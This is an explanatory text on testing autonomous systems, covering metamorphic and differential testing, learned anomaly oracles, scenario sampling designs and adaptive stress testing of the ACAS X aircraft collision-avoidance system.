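In 2018, two researchers used this method on the part of Apollo that finds obstacles in lidar data. Apollo first discards points outside a "region of interest", the road and junctions on its map. Adding points outside that region should therefore not make an obstacle inside it disappear. The relation is *O* ⊆ *O*′, where *O* is the set of obstacles found in the original data and *O*′ is the set found after adding points.

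The researchers ran the software on 1,000 recorded frames, then added random points outside the region in each frame and ran it again. They did this with 10, 100 and 1,000 added points. The software detected fewer obstacles in the second run in 2.7%, 12.1% and 33.5% of the pairs, respectively, although a frame normally contained more than 100,000 points before any were added. In one case, adding 10 points caused the software to miss a pedestrian it had previously detected. The researchers found this error without labelling any obstacles, and Apollo's developers confirmed it.

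The researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have missed a case in which a real pedestrian vanished and a false obstacle appeared. But the tests left out the component that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might have made up for a brief loss, and some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections. The percentages therefore measure inconsistency in one part of the 2018 software, not the chance that a car would overlook someone. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024), a later study of five models including Apollo's, reports that random shifts of less than two centimetres could change the detections by up to 17.5%.

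A metamorphic test can mislead testers if its relation is flawed. In a simulated drone test, researchers rotated the surroundings and expected the drone to behave the same way, but it sometimes had trouble landing. They had rotated every object except the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad. The test did expose a weakness in the drone's vision, but the relation wrongly assumed that the two scenes were equivalent. A relation can also be too strict. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring identical detections before and after a change produces many false alarms, because the detected positions drift slightly.

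In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn traffic rules into relations, such as "if we add a red light at an intersection, the car should slow down". They applied these to edited road videos and asked 15 licensed drivers whether the driving models' responses were reasonable. The relations gave the same verdict as the drivers in 66.2% of cases. In another 14.8% a relation flagged a violation that the drivers didn't see, and in 19% the drivers saw one that the relation missed. About a third of the flagged violations were false alarms by the drivers' standard, although the drivers agreed only moderately with each other.

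The disagreements show how much a short rule leaves out. In one case, a model slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the rule, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another, a model kept its speed when snow was added, which broke the rule, but the drivers thought that was safe.

### Comparing the system with an independent solver

In *differential testing*, testers give the same input to two independent systems and look for differences. The systems can be simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a real defect only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes errors caused by one simulator, but it can also discard a real defect that only one simulator is accurate enough to reveal.

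A tester may also wrongly blame the software when the task was impossible. If a pallet blocks every route through a warehouse, a robot can't deliver its package however well its software works. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool designed to separate such cases from the robot's own errors.

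AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, then gives each task to a search program that can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world. The search program tries sequences of actions in the simulator and backs up whenever one leads to a forbidden state. AIProbe records an agent error if the search finds a safe solution but the agent fails, and an environment error if no safe solution exists.

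The group tried this on a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, an average of about 6,815 had no safe solution. An agent with an accurate model of the game solved all the others, so an oracle that checked only whether the agent reached the goal would have wrongly counted the unsolvable tasks as the agent's failures. When the group removed the lava from the agent's model, the agent also failed about 2,138 tasks that the search program could solve.

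The method depends on the search finishing. In Flappy Bird, a game about flying a bird through gaps between pipes, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks and left them unclassified. The search didn't work at all for a simulated walking robot, because the same actions did not always give exactly the same result. The search can also try a path, fail and go back, while the agent gets only one attempt. In a game where the agent can't see everything, AIProbe could therefore attribute a failure to the agent when the agent lacked information it couldn't obtain.

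Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish avoidable from unavoidable collisions in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*.

### Learning what normal looks like

If nobody can write the rules or build an independent solver, a program can learn what normal runs look like and report those that differ. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, ran robot software repeatedly on an ordinary input and recorded low-level measurements, such as how many instructions it executed and how often it wrote to memory. An algorithm grouped similar runs into clusters. It then gave each new run *p* a score:

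score(*p*) = the smallest value, over all clusters *C*, of *d*(*p*, *C*) / *a*(*C*)

Here *d*(*p*, *C*) is the distance from the run to the centre of the cluster, and *a*(*C*) is the average distance of the cluster's members from that centre. Dividing by *a*(*C*) allows more variation in activities that normally vary a lot. The group reported any run with a score above 1. This is a strict threshold, because some normal runs in a cluster are also farther than average from its centre.

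The group compared the detector's results with hand-written invariants. On a route planner from a research robot, the best version of the detector caught every violation without a false alarm, while crash detection caught 44%. On Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, that version caught half the violations, and a quarter of its alarms were false. Crash detection caught 6%. A simpler version of the detector that recorded only processor time and memory use caught 11%, and half its alarms were false.

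Some of the "false" alarms may have been real failures that the invariants didn't cover, because people rarely write a complete set. But the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the group deliberately corrupted the inputs, which made violations relatively common. Suppose a detector catches half of all failing runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 2,500 of 10,000 runs fail, it gives 1,250 correct alarms and 375 false ones. If only 10 fail, it gives 5 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

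The measurements also omit the values the software handles. A robot may execute the same instructions at 5 m/s as at 15 m/s, so this detector cannot flag a speed-limit violation, which a one-line invariant would catch.

### Passing for the wrong reason

All these oracles can pass a run that should worry the tester. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of a vehicle that avoids a pedestrian only because its partly random route planner happened to pick a clear path.

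AIProbe's results include a similar case, in which removing essential information made a system look better when judged by failures alone. The standard version of a simulated system for avoiding collisions between aircraft failed about 263 solvable tasks, but a version that received no information about the distance to the other aircraft failed only about 120. Mehta and colleagues found that the defective versions flew faster and covered more distance, which kept them clear of collisions.

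To compare the oracles, suppose a simulated delivery vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian stepping off the right-hand kerb. Its planner happens to choose a path on the left, so the vehicle passes her at a distance of 2 metres. The table gives a plausible check for each kind of oracle, with its result.

| Oracle | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and hang detection | The software keeps running | Pass |
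| Limit on one quantity | The vehicle stays at least 1 metre from any person | Pass |
| Rule over several quantities and time | The vehicle detects any visible person within 20 metres in half a second | Fail |
| Metamorphic relation | Moving the pedestrian into the vehicle's path does not cause a collision | Fail |
| Independent planner | The vehicle completes any task the planner can complete safely | Pass |
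| Learned anomaly detector | The software runs much as it does on normal trips | Probably pass |

The anomaly detector would probably pass the run because software that hasn't detected the pedestrian behaves much as it would on an empty street. The detection rule works because it checks an intermediate step as well as the outcome. The rule needs the vehicle's list of detected objects and a reliable record of where the pedestrian was. A simulator can provide that record, but it usually isn't available on a public road.

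For the metamorphic test, the tester needs to observe only the vehicle's behaviour, but the second run has to repeat the first run's random choices. Otherwise the planner might pick the right-hand path and miss the pedestrian by luck again. The choice of relation also matters, because a tester who removed the pedestrian and expected the vehicle to drive differently would wrongly fail a vehicle that had seen her and correctly judged its path to be clear.

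A tester who has neither option can repeat the original run with new random choices. If the planner picks a safe path 70% of the time, the chance of it passing ten runs in a row by luck is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Repetition doesn't help if the vehicle always picks the same path, because a vehicle that passes once by luck will then pass every time, and may still hit someone standing a little further to the left.

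Checking only for collisions also misses less dramatic errors. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes four runs in which Apollo hit no pedestrian but never reached its destination. Apollo detected the pedestrian late, slowed down and then followed them instead of waiting for them to pass. The oracle in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives a separate verdict on each property it checks, so a run like this could pass on safety and fail on performance.

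A failing verdict can also mislead, because it identifies a symptom rather than its cause. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started with a simulated collision in which another road user was in the car's path, and asked a language model for variations. Given only the label "collision", the model produced one variation that made the car run a red light instead. A developer could not use that variation to check whether a fix for the original collision had worked.

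## How are scenarios varied at random?

Testers describe a scenario in numbers and change only those numbers, so they can vary it without turning it into a different scenario. One description can then produce thousands of runs, and the tester knows exactly how each run differs from the others.

### From a situation to numbers

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of a car". A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each one a range or a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it.

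Suppose the car approaches the crossing at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the tester varies five parameters:

- walking speed, from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s
- starting distance, meaning how far the car is from the crossing when the pedestrian steps off the kerb, from 10 to 60 m
- lighting, from 1 lux (a dark street) to 10,000 lux (daylight)
- road friction, from 0.2 (packed snow) to 0.9 (dry tarmac)
- sensor noise, the typical error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, from 0 to 0.5 m

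The distribution a tester chooses for each condition affects the results. If the tester draws lighting evenly between 1 and 10,000 lux, only about one test in a thousand will be darker than 10 lux, so the campaign will include almost no night conditions. Drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step gets the same share, puts a quarter of the tests below 10 lux.

A sensor noise parameter fixes only the typical size of the error. The simulator still draws a new error for every measurement, so two runs of the same concrete scenario can end differently unless the tester also fixes the random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its draws. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) treats the individual errors as parameters. Its crosswalk scenario has six parameters at every time step, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors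 in her measured position and velocity, so the number of parameters grows with the length of the run.

A more basic problem is that the pedestrian often crosses the car's path before or after the car arrives. Suppose the car is 2 m wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. If the tester draws walking speed and starting distance independently and uniformly from the ranges above, the pedestrian will be in the car's path when it arrives in only about 24% of the tests. In the rest, the car would miss her even if it didn't react to her.

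Testers can avoid this by linking the pedestrian's movement to the car's. In *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020), the pedestrian starts walking when the car is 2.5 seconds away, whatever its speed. *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (2022) describes a simulated pedestrian who keeps adjusting her speed so that she and the car reach the collision point together. This saves the tester from finding the right starting values by trial and error, but it assumes that she knows the car's distance and speed perfectly and that she is trying to collide with it, which few real pedestrians do.

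Physical tests restrict the parameters further. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) fixed the starting positions and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line at 1 m/s so that simulated tests could be repeated on a track. It varied only when she started, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. A car could pass all of these tests and still fail to react to someone running.

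### Choosing the combinations

The most obvious design is a grid, which tests every combination of a few chosen values of each parameter. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), on an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians by machine learning, uses four walking speeds, seven crossing angles and ten distances, which makes 280 scenarios for each direction of crossing. A grid is easy to explain and repeat, but it grows too fast for more than a few parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than 18 years at a minute per run. A grid also leaves gaps between its values. The 280 scenarios include only walking speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, so they would miss a failure that occurs only near 2.5 m/s.

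With *independent random draws*, the tester picks a new value for every parameter in every test, so the same 280 tests would include 280 different walking speeds. The tester can stop at any point or add more tests later, and the mathematics is simple. But random draws leave parts of a parameter's range untested. If a tester divides the range of walking speeds into ten equal intervals and draws ten speeds, three or four of the intervals will typically be empty.

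*Latin hypercube sampling* prevents such gaps. For *N* tests, the tester divides each parameter's range into *N* equal intervals, draws one value from each interval, and shuffles the values of each parameter separately before combining them. Five tests of the pedestrian crossing might look like this, with lighting divided on a logarithmic scale:

| Test | Walking speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | Lighting (lux) | Friction | Sensor noise (m) |
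|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 52 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 27 | 900 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 38 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 14 | 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 45 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Every column has one value from each fifth of its range. This suits computationally demanding simulations, where the tester can do perhaps a hundred runs and doesn't know which parameters matter. The guarantee applies only to each parameter separately, so an unlucky shuffle could pair slow walkers with slippery roads every time. The tester also has to choose *N* in advance.

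Mehta and colleagues use Latin hypercube sampling to generate the environments and tasks for AIProbe, their tool for separating an agent's errors from impossible tasks. AIProbe found more distinct failures than two fuzzing tools in four of five simulated settings. The group did not compare Latin hypercube sampling with independent draws, so the result doesn't show how much the sampling method contributed.

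A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list of points, each placed to fill gaps left by the earlier ones. For one parameter scaled from 0 to 1, it begins 0, 1/2, 3/4, 1/4, 3/8, 7/8, 5/8, 1/8. Each eighth of the range contains one of these first eight points, and the next eight fall between them. Each further parameter has its own version of the sequence, arranged so that the combinations also spread out. Unlike with a Latin hypercube, testers can add points as testing continues, although coverage is most even when the number of tests is a power of two. The method works well for mapping how an outcome such as stopping distance varies with a few parameters. With dozens of parameters, the combinations become even only after a very large number of tests. Because the points aren't random, a tester who wants to estimate statistical error has to randomize them, usually by scrambling the sequence.

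*Pairwise testing*, a combinatorial design, suits parameters with a few distinct values, such as the type of road or the version of the software. Every value of each parameter must appear with every value of each other parameter in at least one test. If two parameters have five values each, they form 25 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of those pairs, so the design needs at least 25 tests however many other parameters there are.

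For the pedestrian crossing, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of levels for any two parameters. The levels of each parameter are numbered from 0 to 4, and there is one test for every combination of walking speed *i* and starting distance *j*. That test uses lighting level *i* + *j*, friction level *i* + 2*j* and noise level *i* + 3*j*, with 5 subtracted as often as necessary to get a number from 0 to 4. This construction works for up to six parameters with five levels each. Ten such parameters need more than 25 tests, but still only a few dozen, compared with nearly ten million to test every combination.

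Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it leaves out most combinations of three or more values. Suppose the car fails only if the pedestrian walks fast, the street is dark and the road is slippery. Three parameters with five levels each have 125 combinations, so 25 tests have at most a one-in-five chance of including the one that fails. Like the grid, pairwise testing also misses values between the levels.

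### The chance of finding a failure

For independent draws, a tester can calculate the chance of meeting a failure. Let *p* be the share of the sampled space in which the system fails. One draw misses that region with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, because they are independent, so at least one hits it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the car fails only when each of four parameters falls in a particular tenth of its range, say for fast walkers at short distances on dark, slippery roads. The fifth parameter, sensor noise, makes no difference. Then *p* = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, and 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of hitting the region at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 draws, the value of *N* at which (0.9999)ᴺ falls to 0.05. For any small region, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* draws.

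Each additional parameter that must fall in a particular tenth of its range to cause a failure multiplies the number of random tests needed to find that failure by ten, on average. Parameters that don't affect the failure don't increase this number, which is a large advantage over a grid. If four parameters must each fall in a particular tenth, a Latin hypercube of 10,000 points puts an average of one point in the failure region, the same as independent draws, and misses the region about as often.

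The formula assumes that the system fails on every run in the region and that the oracle detects every failure. If the system fails on only half of those runs, *p* is effectively half as large and the tester needs about 60,000 draws. A tester looking for unknown failures is still more likely to find them by running new scenarios than by repeating old ones. Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot whose controller chooses its actions partly at random, so they ran each of 512 scenarios 50 times, or 25,600 runs in all. For a region with *p* = 0.0001 where the robot always fails, 512 independently drawn scenarios have a 5% chance of finding it, while 25,600 different ones would have a 92% chance.

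### Even coverage or realistic frequencies?

The region's share *p* depends on how the tester draws the parameters. Uniform sampling gives every part of a range the same weight, even parts that rarely occur in use. Sampling from the operational profile draws each condition as often as it occurs in use.

Suppose the car fails when both friction and lighting are in the lowest tenth of their ranges. Uniform sampling puts 1% of the tests in that region, so about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding the failure. If only one journey in a thousand involves such conditions, sampling from the operational profile needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance.

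Uniform sampling is usually better for finding rare failures, but many of its tests cover conditions that few users will meet. Sampling from the operational profile focuses testing on the failures that users are most likely to encounter. It is also the natural starting point for estimating a real-world failure rate, which a raw count of failures under uniform sampling cannot provide.

Realistic scenarios must match how often conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Slippery roads are more common on winter nights, so darkness and slippery roads coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose 1% of journeys are on slippery roads and 10% are in the dark. Drawing the two conditions independently would combine them in 0.1% of tests, but if half of the slippery journeys are in the dark, the true figure is 0.5%. To match that figure, the tester needs records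 of which conditions occurred together, and a new product may have none.

*Importance sampling* is a compromise in which the tester makes extreme values more common than they are in real use and records by how much. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* doubles the spread of the disturbances in its comparison method. If an error follows a normal distribution, values more than three standard deviations from the average occur in 0.27% of draws. Doubling the spread raises this to about 13%.

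### Excluding impossible scenarios

Random draws also produce situations that no car could handle. A car travelling at 10 m/s that takes 0.2 seconds to react covers 2 m before it brakes, and then needs another *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* is the friction and *g* is 9.81 m/s². In test 4 of the table, the car needs 13.6 m in total and the pedestrian steps out at 14 m, so the car can just stop. At a friction of 0.3, it would need 19 m. If the tester draws starting distance and friction evenly from the chosen ranges, the car cannot stop before the crossing in about 7% of the tests.

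A tester can discard such combinations before the run. For example, AIProbe's scenario files let the permitted range of one parameter depend on another, so the number of lava tiles in its grid game can't exceed the number of squares. But when other drivers react during the run, the starting values don't determine whether the situation will be fair, so the tester has to judge it afterwards.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, do this for motorway driving. A learned adversary drives a second car and tries to make the tested car crash. After every collision, a program checks whether the adversary had left the tested car enough room when it began its manoeuvre. If both cars are in the same lane, the required gap is

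*d* = (*v*₂² − *v*₁²)/(2*a*) + *v*₂*t* + 5 metres

Here *v*₂ is the speed of the following car, *v*₁ is the speed of the leading car, *a* is the braking deceleration of both (5 m/s²), and *t* is the follower's reaction time (0.2 seconds). When both cars travel at 25 m/s, the required gap is 10 m. If the adversary pulls in at 20 m/s in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s, the required gap is 32.5 m. The program labels a collision invalid if the adversary cut in or braked with less than the required gap, or accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane. All other collisions count as valid failures.

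The label also determines what the adversary learns, because only a valid failure earns it the full reward. The group compared this with an older method in which the adversary earned the same reward for any collision. That adversary could react to the tested car, but it found fewer valid failures than a method that fixed all the adversary's moves before the run. The group suspects that it had learned to cause collisions that weren't valid failures.

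*Dynasto* then replays the adversary's successful moves from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, which a search algorithm chooses within set limits. With 4,000 runs each, this method found 60–70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. Replacing the search with random draws produced fewer failures overall but only slightly fewer distinct kinds of failure, and the difference in kinds was not statistically significant.

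The experiments used a simple two-dimensional simulator with two cars, and the group checked its rules against 50 scenarios that people had labelled. The required gap depends on the tested car's own speed, so if that car drives too fast, the gap grows and a crash that a more careful driver would have avoided may be classed as the adversary's fault. Similarly, a tester who discards every case in which the car can't stop from 10 m/s on snow will never find out that the car should have slowed down before the pedestrian crossing.

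### Randomisation in training and in testing

*Domain randomisation* began as a way to train learned systems. Developers vary the simulator's lighting, friction, sensor noise and other settings during training so the model doesn't come to rely on any one of them. The Department of Defense also recommends it for testing, and suggests varying both the surroundings and the machine itself, such as the limits on its motors. Its guidebook warns that badly chosen randomisation can bias the results and that setting realistic ranges takes expertise.

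Training uses failures to change the model, while testing keeps the model fixed and records failures as findings. Because the same program can generate scenarios for both, developers may be tempted to use the same ranges for both.

Suppose developers train a car on friction values between 0.5 and 0.9. At 10 m/s it needs at most about 12 m to stop, so it may learn to start braking when a pedestrian is 15 m ahead. A test with new random draws from the same range will contain thousands of scenarios that are new to the car, and it will stop in all of them. At a friction of 0.3, it needs 19 m and hits the pedestrian. The test can show whether the car merely memorised its training scenarios, but not what happens outside the range, because neither the training nor the test includes roads that slippery.

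Wider ranges would expose this failure, but they don't help if the training and the test both lack the same arrangement. Hodge and colleagues trained their robot to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room while avoiding obstacles, some of which the simulator scattered at random. Obstacles placed independently rarely line up into a wall, so a robot can practise on a huge number of random layouts, and pass a random test, with almost no experience of walls.

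### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write "a wall of obstacles between the robot and the tile" directly, because it works from descriptions instead of drawing each position separately. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose using language models throughout drone testing. One model would turn a developer's request into a structured scenario, another would translate it for a particular simulator, and a third would examine the flight record and suggest the next test. If a drone searching a forested canyon lost sight of a missing person when gusts coincided with poor satellite positioning, the system might suggest stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. A developer would review every suggestion.

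This is an early design, and the group reports no experiment with it. The paper mentions savings of 50–80% in testing effort, but that figure reflects the expectations of practitioners interviewed about automation.

Hodge and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind that can run on a laptop. One language model receives a description of the room, the robot and its requirements, and writes four layouts at a time. A second model criticises them, the first revises them, and ordinary software checks their format. The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the system prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for layouts unlike the recent ones.

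The group compared 512 of the language models' layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed its task in 82.0% of the runs on random layouts with one to ten obstacles, and in 79.6% with five to ten. It succeeded less often and collided more on the language models' layouts, which included circles, T-junctions and blocking lines. But those layouts covered less of the room, with obstacles clustered along eight compass directions, and they usually contained the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles. Random layouts with that many obstacles and tiles would also have been harder than average. Without a comparison with such layouts, it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the arrangement of the obstacles and how much from crowding.

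Some layouts had more than the ten obstacles the instructions allowed, so part of the testing took place outside the robot's intended conditions. The group also reports that the robot sometimes got boxed in, and no independent planner checked whether each task was possible.

The models' descriptions did not reliably indicate how difficult a layout was. A layout with obstacles "placed in strategic positions to block the most direct routes" caused no collisions or timeouts. A revised version of another layout had fewer obstacles near the start, supposedly to make it more reliable. Over the 50 runs, collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15.

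Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for 10,000 scenarios in which an agent would probably fail, and compared them with AIProbe's Latin hypercube samples. For the aircraft collision-avoidance system, GPT-4o's scenarios produced many more failures but covered about an eightieth as much of the space of possible scenarios. The paper's tables give conflicting failure counts for the Latin hypercube samples, so the size of the difference in failures is uncertain.

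In the lava game, the agent with an accurate model failed 8,793 of GPT-4o's tasks and about 2,000 fewer of AIProbe's. It failed AIProbe's tasks only when they had no safe solution, so most of the additional GPT-4o tasks it failed were probably also impossible for any agent to complete.

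## How can a search find failures that random sampling misses?

Suppose a randomly chosen test ends with a car missing a pedestrian by 20 centimetres. A person watching would probably try something similar next, perhaps with the pedestrian walking slightly faster. Random sampling draws the next scenario from the full parameter ranges again, regardless of the near miss. A search algorithm scores each run, usually by how close the system came to failing, and concentrates later runs around the ones that scored best.

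A search can need far fewer tests than random sampling. If the car hits the pedestrian only when four parameters each fall in a particular tenth of their ranges, random sampling needs about 10,000 tests on average to find the failure. But if the miss distance shrinks whenever one of the four enters its critical tenth, whatever the others are, a tester can adjust one parameter at a time. The tester tries ten walking speeds, one from each tenth of the range, keeps the one with the smallest miss distance, and does the same for the other three parameters, finding the failure in 40 tests.

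The search saves tests only if the score changes as the inputs get closer to a failure. If the miss distance stays the same until all four parameters have the values that cause the failure, the 40 tests don't show which way to adjust them, and the search does no better than random sampling. A speed check that fails only on NaN has the same problem, because 9 m/s is no closer to NaN than 2 m/s is. A dictionary of exceptional values is still the better tool for such faults.

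### Adaptive stress testing

Another driver can always swerve into a car's path at the last moment, so a thorough search will nearly always find some crash. Developers need to know which crashes are likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

Adaptive stress testing treats the simulation as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its total reward, usually trains the car or robot as the agent. In adaptive stress testing, the agent is the tester's program, and its actions are disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors or another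 driver's steering. The system under test is part of the simulator, so the tester's program doesn't need to know how that system works.

The reward depends on what happens at each step:

- While the run continues, the program receives log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the disturbance *x* in the current state.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
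- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying them, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

Suppose gusts can push a drone into a mast, and their strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The log-probability of a gust of strength *x* is then −*x*²/2, plus a constant that is the same for every gust. The search finds two four-step runs that end in a collision:

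| Run | Gusts | Cost in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| One very strong gust | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4²/2 = 8 |
| Four moderate gusts | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5 |

The costs differ by 3.5, so the second run is e³·⁵ ≈ 33 times as likely, and the program returns that one. A tester who thought only about extreme weather might have tried the single strong gust and overlooked the four moderate ones.

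This calculation assumes that each gust is independent of the one before, as Lee and colleagues assume for their disturbances. Real gusts tend to come in groups, which would make the second run even more likely by comparison.

The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large enough to rank failures ahead of safe flights. Suppose a collision earns no bonus and a miss adds one penalty point per metre. A calm flight that passes 3 metres from the mast then gets only 3 penalty points, fewer than either collision, so the program would return a flight in which nothing went wrong. At 100 points per metre, the calm flight gets 300 penalty points, more than either collision.

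### How the program searches

Many simulators don't let a tester read or set their internal state. Lee and colleagues solve this by controlling the random seed. At each step, the search program supplies a seed, which the simulator uses to generate the next disturbance. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier moment by restarting the simulation and supplying the same seeds up to that point. Developers can replay a failure in the same way.

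The group searches with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that programmers also use for games such as Go. It builds a tree whose branches are seeds, and each run extends it as follows:

1. Starting from the beginning of the simulation, the program follows the most promising branch at each point. From time to time it adds a new branch with a random seed.
2. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and finishes the run with random seeds.
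3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every branch it followed.

The most promising branch is the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *Q* is the branch's average total reward so far, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of times the program has visited the point where the branch starts, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours branches the program has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 100, and a point has two branches, one averaging −200 after 50 tries and the other averaging −260 after 5. Their values are about −171.7 and −170.5, so the program tries the second branch again despite its worse average.

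There are so many possible seeds that the program could choose a new one every time, which would amount to random sampling. It therefore limits the number of branches at a point to *kN*^α, where *N* is the number of times it has visited that point. With the group's settings of *k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point visited 2,000 times has at most about 320 branches, so the program has to retry some of them repeatedly.

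Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, however, so tree search can't make small adjustments to a good disturbance. *Deep reinforcement learning* can make them, using a neural network that takes the state of the simulation and outputs the average and spread of a distribution. The program draws the next disturbance from this distribution, and training gradually shifts the distribution towards disturbances that earned more reward.

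### Near-collisions in the air

Large passenger and cargo aircraft in the United States and many other countries must carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The established system is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). Lee and colleagues helped validate its successor, ACAS X, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other.

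Each simulation began with two aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together. The courses were drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The search controlled only how the pilots flew on their own initiative. Once ACAS X gave an instruction, the pilots obeyed its vertical part perfectly after five seconds, or after three seconds if it changed an earlier instruction. The sensors had no noise.

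The group searched 100 such encounters, with 2,000 runs each, and found a near-collision in 18. It found 25 in another 100 encounters, in which three aircraft flew towards the same point. When the group gave random sampling and tree search equal computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found no near-collisions at any of the time limits tested, while tree search found more as the limit increased.

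The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near-collisions, so the 18% figure isn't an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. In a separate simulation of nearly six million encounters, which Lee and colleagues cite, a later version had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. The search found no near-collision in the other 82 encounters, but the group couldn't tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

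Most of the failures had several causes. In one, ACAS X issued a climb instruction, but the aircraft dropped below the other one during the five seconds before its pilot responded. It then climbed towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilots responded too late for the correction to work. No single event was enough to cause the failure, and a few seconds' difference in timing might have prevented it.

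With three aircraft, the search found a more fundamental problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with one of each pair climbing and the other descending. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In several of the encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so they didn't separate vertically. The developers already knew about this design fault and were working on it, but the search found it without any information about where to look.

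### Where the new system does worse than the old one

ACAS X was safer than TCAS overall, but it could still fail in situations that TCAS handled. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for such cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* by running two simulators side by side, one with each system, using the same seeds. The reward is the ordinary outcome reward for ACAS X minus that for TCAS, plus the log-probabilities of both runs.

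Suppose a failure earns no bonus. If both systems fail, the score is 0 − 0 = 0. If the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet under both systems, the score is −800 + 800 = 0. If ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 800 feet apart, the score is 0 + 800 = 800. The search therefore favours encounters in which ACAS X does badly and TCAS does well.

The group searched 2,700 encounters for three hours each, or about 11 months of computing on a single processor. They kept the ten best runs from each encounter and found 28 near-collisions, from only 10 encounters. When they swapped the two systems and looked for cases where only TCAS failed, they found 39, from 22 encounters. The number of encounters is the better comparison because several runs from one encounter may show much the same failure.

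Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled. After the two systems give different instructions, the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in the two simulators, so some of the difference in outcome may be due to chance.

The failures pointed to a deliberate compromise in the design. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS does, and in one large set of simulated encounters it issued fewer than half as many alerts. But later alerts leave pilots less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they had passed each other's altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter with TCAS, the aircraft received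 no instructions and passed safely.

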